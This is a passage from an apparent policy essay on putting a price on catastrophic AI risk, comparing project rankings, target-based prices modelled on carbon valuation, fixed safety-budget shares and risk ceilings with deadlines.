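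| Social net at $340 billion a point | −$0.04 billion | −$0.5 billion | +$3.1 billion | +$2.0 billion |

Open safety research now ranks first and capability research last. The order and the decision to fund only the two safety projects are the same at both prices, even though one price is a hundred times the other. With these effects, the order stops changing once the price passes $225 billion a point. A donor who uses the malaria benchmark and an official who uses the value of a statistical life could therefore agree on the ranking even though their prices differ by a factor of 80.

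Changing a single risk estimate affects the ranking more than changing the price of risk. If the dual-use technique speeds up capability research twice as much as assumed, that speedup adds 0.012 points of risk instead of 0.006, and the project's net effect is to raise risk by 0.002 points. Its social return falls to −$67 billion at the high price and −$0.08 billion at the low one. It ranks below the data centre in both cases, and the government should not fund it. If the open safety project finds only what another team was about to publish, it removes no extra catastrophic risk and loses $300 million at any price of risk, even with its other benefits included.

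However, the ranking depends as much on the projects' effects on risk as on the price, because the two are multiplied. Dividing all four effects by a hundred has the same result as dividing the price by a hundred. If the effects were a hundredth of the values in the table and the price were $340 billion, capability research would again rank first and open safety research last.

The evidence does, though. The two prices differ by a factor of a hundred. Here is what $1 billion would achieve at three rates from the earlier sections, assuming that each project could simply be scaled up or down:

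| Basis for the estimate | Fall in probability from $1 billion | Worth at $34 trillion a point | Worth at $340 billion a point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones's baseline | 0.000012 points | $0.4 billion | $0.004 billion |
| Shulman and Thornley's package | 0.00025 points | $8.5 billion | $0.085 billion |
| The project against deception, after three corrections | 0.9 points | $31 trillion | $306 billion |

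The lowest and highest rates differ by a factor of about 75,000. The last rate is absurd as a forecast for $1 billion, since a hundred similar projects would overlap. A wrong price also multiplies every project's effect by the same factor, whereas each risk estimate has its own error, and some of those errors may reverse the sign. For example, the data centre might raise the risk by running more unsafe agents, or lower it slightly by taking customers from a more careless competitor.

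The government may do better to pay for information before deciding whether to fund a project. Suppose it thinks dual-use safety research is equally likely to lower risk by 0.004 points or raise it by 0.002. At $340 billion a point, the average social return is about $940 million, so without further evidence the government should fund the project. A study that revealed the true effect would save $80 million half the time, so it is worth up to $40 million. At $34 trillion a point, the study is worth up to about $34 billion. The higher people think the price of risk is, the more they should value finding out which safety projects also speed up capability.

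### Setting the price from a target

A government can also derive a price of risk from a limit on how much risk it will accept. It lists the available measures from lowest to highest cost per percentage point of risk reduced, then works down the list until it meets the limit. The cost per point of the last measure it needs becomes the price of risk for all other decisions. This price is the multiplier from the earlier chip example, with a limit on risk in place of a limit on chips.

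| Measure | Cost | Risk removed | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10 billion | 0.5 points | $20 billion |
| B | $30 billion | 0.3 points | $100 billion |
| C | $200 billion | 0.4 points | $500 billion |

To remove 0.8 points, the government needs A and B, and the price is $100 billion a point. To remove 1 point, it also needs half of C, and the price rises to $500 billion a point. Any new project that removes risk for less than the current price should replace part of the most expensive measure in use. The method doesn't require a value for human life or a position on future generations, because those questions are considered when the limit is chosen, and a legislature can debate that choice openly.

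Carbon dioxide has been valued using both approaches. In the United States, economists estimated the damage from one more tonne by modelling the extra warming it would cause and the cost of that warming in each later year, then calculating what the total was worth today. Since 2009, British officials have based carbon values on the cost of meeting the country's emission targets.

| Carbon value for a tonne emitted in 2020 | Basis | Amount |
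|---|---|---|
| US, first Trump administration | Damage inside the United States | About $1–7 |
| US, interim value of 2021 | Damage worldwide, 3% discount rate | $51 |
| US Environmental Protection Agency, 2023 | Damage worldwide, 2% discount rate | $190 |
| UK, 2021 | Cost of meeting the net-zero target | £241 |

The American values changed mainly because successive governments chose different discount rates and disagreed about whether to count harm abroad, although newer damage studies also raised the 2023 figure. In January 2025, President Trump withdrew the federal agencies' shared values and disbanded the group responsible for them. In May, the White House budget office told agencies to leave the damage from greenhouse gases out of their analyses unless a law required them to include it. A price of catastrophic AI risk based on damage would face the same disputes over harm abroad and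 how much to discount harm to future generations, and the dispute over future generations would be much larger.

The British method has lasted longer, but it isn't neutral, because its price is only as defensible as the emissions target it's based on. When Parliament replaced the target of an 80 percent cut with net zero, the government recalculated its values, and the one for 2030 roughly tripled. The range is also wide, at 50 percent either side of the central value, because officials have to guess what clean technology will cost.

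### What AI lacks

To copy the British method for AI, a government would first need an agreed target. One precedent outside climate policy dates from 1986, when the American nuclear regulator set a goal that living near a reactor should add no more than 0.1 percent to a person's risk of accidental death. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) traces today's standards for defence and other safety-critical systems to risk thresholds from the nuclear arms race, and objects to citing a race with China as a reason to abandon such limits for AI. This history suggests that a country can set risk limits even during an arms race.

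For AI there are only proposed limits. The AI Futures Project, whose judgments Gan uses, gives the example of 1 percent existential risk per company per month. If three companies stayed at that limit for 18 months, the cumulative hazard would be 0.54 and the probability of catastrophe about 42 percent. At $34 trillion per percentage point of risk, each company would also impose an expected loss every month greater than annual US GDP. Anyone who accepts both the limit and the price has contradictory views about how much risk is tolerable.

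AI risk also lacks a unit that inspectors can measure. A tonne of carbon dioxide has nearly the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from, and a power station's operator can calculate its emissions from its fuel bills. No instrument measures the hazard from an AI laboratory, so the "risk removed" column in the list of measures above would consist of expert judgments, and any errors in them would carry over into the price. If measure B really removed 0.15 points instead of 0.3, its cost would be $200 billion a point, and the government would miss its target without knowing it. Setting a target avoids the argument over what a life is worth, but the government would still have to estimate what safety work achieves, which is harder.

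### A fixed share of the research budget

Some funding rules don't use prices. In *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress* (2024), Yoshua Bengio and 24 co-authors called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use.

The best argument for a fixed share is that a regulator can apply it without estimating the probability of catastrophe or how much a safety project would reduce it. Accountants can check most of the spending. If every leading laboratory has to follow the rule, none loses ground to the others by obeying it. Private laboratories also have an incentive to spend too little on safety, so a rule that makes them spend more could improve on their own choices even if a third is not the ideal share.

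By the earlier rough estimate, Anthropic's safety compute cost about $360 million in the first half of 2026. Raising it to a third of the company's non-customer compute would have brought that to nearly $2 billion. If the extra spending achieved little, one company would have wasted about $1.6 billion in six months.

The model in Gan's work on risk ceilings gives a rough idea of the benefit. Capability and safety research together start with 55 percent of a laboratory's compute, so giving safety a third of that raises its share of the laboratory's compute from 5 to about 18 percent. Because returns to safety compute diminish, learning becomes only about 46 percent faster. Capability research's share falls from 50 to 37 percent, which delays the end of the takeoff by less than two months.

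When the rule is wrong, the result is added risk. Gan proves that if a rule fixes each use's share of compute in advance, new models arrive on the same dates however productive safety research turns out to be. At the productivity Gan assumes, the final model under the one-third rule has a hazard of about 0.24 a month from use alone, or a 21 percent chance of catastrophe each month. If safety research is half as productive and the laboratory still follows the rule, the hazard is about 0.81 a month, or a 56 percent chance.

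A company can also meet the target by changing its labels. Anthropic could report a higher safety share just by reversing how it classifies work that serves safety and capability equally. The dual-use project in the ranking would then count as safety spending even if it raised the risk.

The effect of a minimum share for safety research also depends on how the remaining compute is used. The AI Futures Project's example of minimum shares reserves 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for published safety research. That leaves at most 5 percent for capability research, so the rule would mainly limit the pace of that research. Bengio and his co-authors set no minimum for customers, so a laboratory could keep up its capability spending by enlarging the whole research budget.

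### Risk ceilings with deadlines

A risk ceiling limits the danger directly and lets the schedule adjust. A laboratory must keep its monthly hazard at or below the ceiling, and if it gets too close, it has to slow down and do more safety research. Gan combines the ceiling with the earlier model's 12-month limit on delay, here called a deadline, and asks when a regulator can promise both.

In the main scenario, the ceiling is 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a hazard of 2.82 a month just from being in use, about 57 times the ceiling. Knowledge S multiplies hazard by e^(−S), so the laboratory needs

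S ≥ ln(2.82 / 0.0492) ≈ 4.05.

Even if all compute went to safety research, knowledge would grow by only about 0.236 a month, so no laboratory could comply in less than

4.05 / 0.236 ≈ 17.2 months.

The full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and the deadline allows 12 more, so the laboratory has 30 months to do the 17.2 months of safety research it needs. But if safety research is less than 57 percent (17.2 / 30) as productive as Gan assumes, the laboratory runs out of time, whatever order it does the work in.

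That calculation is optimistic because it leaves no compute for building the model. Gan therefore looks for a policy that works, and calls it "learn-then-replay". The laboratory spends a year putting all its compute into safety research, then follows the full-speed development path a year late. By then its stock of compute has quadrupled, so development that would have needed half the stock needs only an eighth, and the rest goes to safety research. This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. Between 57 and 69 percent, Gan's results don't show whether some other policy could succeed.

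At 69 percent productivity, learn-then-replay leaves an 8 percent probability of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent in the main full-speed scenario. But customers get no services for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years.

The best argument for a ceiling on risk is that it limits what people care about. Ineffective spending doesn't help a laboratory meet the ceiling, but an unusually good safety method lets it move faster. Unlike a spending target, a ceiling also gives the laboratory's owner a private reason to want safety research that works.

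If safety research is only a quarter as productive as assumed, the laboratory needs at least 69 months, and the final model arrives more than four years late. A regulator who had promised a one-year limit would then have to break one of the two promises, probably under pressure from companies and while a rival was catching up. Gan treats the rival's response as a fixed deadline and assumes that the laboratory obeys the rule, so the real choice could be harder.

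Assessors also have to estimate the hazard that the ceiling limits. If their estimate is a third of the true value, a laboratory that appears to be exactly at the ceiling actually has a hazard of 0.148 a month, or a 14 percent chance of catastrophe each month instead of 5 percent. The calculation no longer includes the price of risk, but it still depends on the hazard, its worst-measured input.

Disagreement about the overall level of risk doesn't always change how productive safety research must be. If the full-speed probability of catastrophe is 25 percent instead of 75 and the ceiling falls in proportion, the required productivity stays the same. If the probability is 25 percent but the ceiling stays at 0.0492 a month, the laboratory needs only about 10.5 months of learning, and it could still keep its promises with safety research as little as 35 percent as productive as assumed.

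### Choosing which error to live with

In 1974 Martin Weitzman compared fixing the price of an activity with fixing its quantity when costs are uncertain. Gan's two kinds of rule differ in a similar way, because each fixes one thing and lets another vary when something unexpected happens.

| Rule | What it fixes | What varies if safety research disappoints | What inspectors must observe |
|---|---|---|---|
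| Price of risk | What a project may cost per point of risk removed | Total spending and total risk | Each project's effect on risk |
| Fixed share | The division of spending or compute | Risk | How companies classify their work |
| Risk ceiling | The monthly hazard | The arrival date of new models | The hazard itself |

Weitzman found that a limit on quantity works better when harm rises steeply past the limit, and a price works better when the cost of compliance rises steeply. Both conditions hold for catastrophic AI risk. Losing control for a month could be irreversible, which favours a limit. But as productivity falls, the delay needed to stay within the limit grows without bound, which favours a price, or at least a limit that a regulator can relax on stated terms.

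The fixed share is the most practical rule to adopt first because, at present, it is the only one that relies on something inspectors could check. It would be a poor rule to keep unchanged once there was good evidence about what safety research achieves. Gan's results suggest how much customers could gain from that evidence. A regulator who knows only that productivity is at least 69 percent of the assumed value has to impose the year of learning, and customers lose 13 percent of five years' services. If the regulator could establish that productivity is at least the full assumed value, seven and a half months of learning would keep both promises, and customers would lose 4.1 percent.
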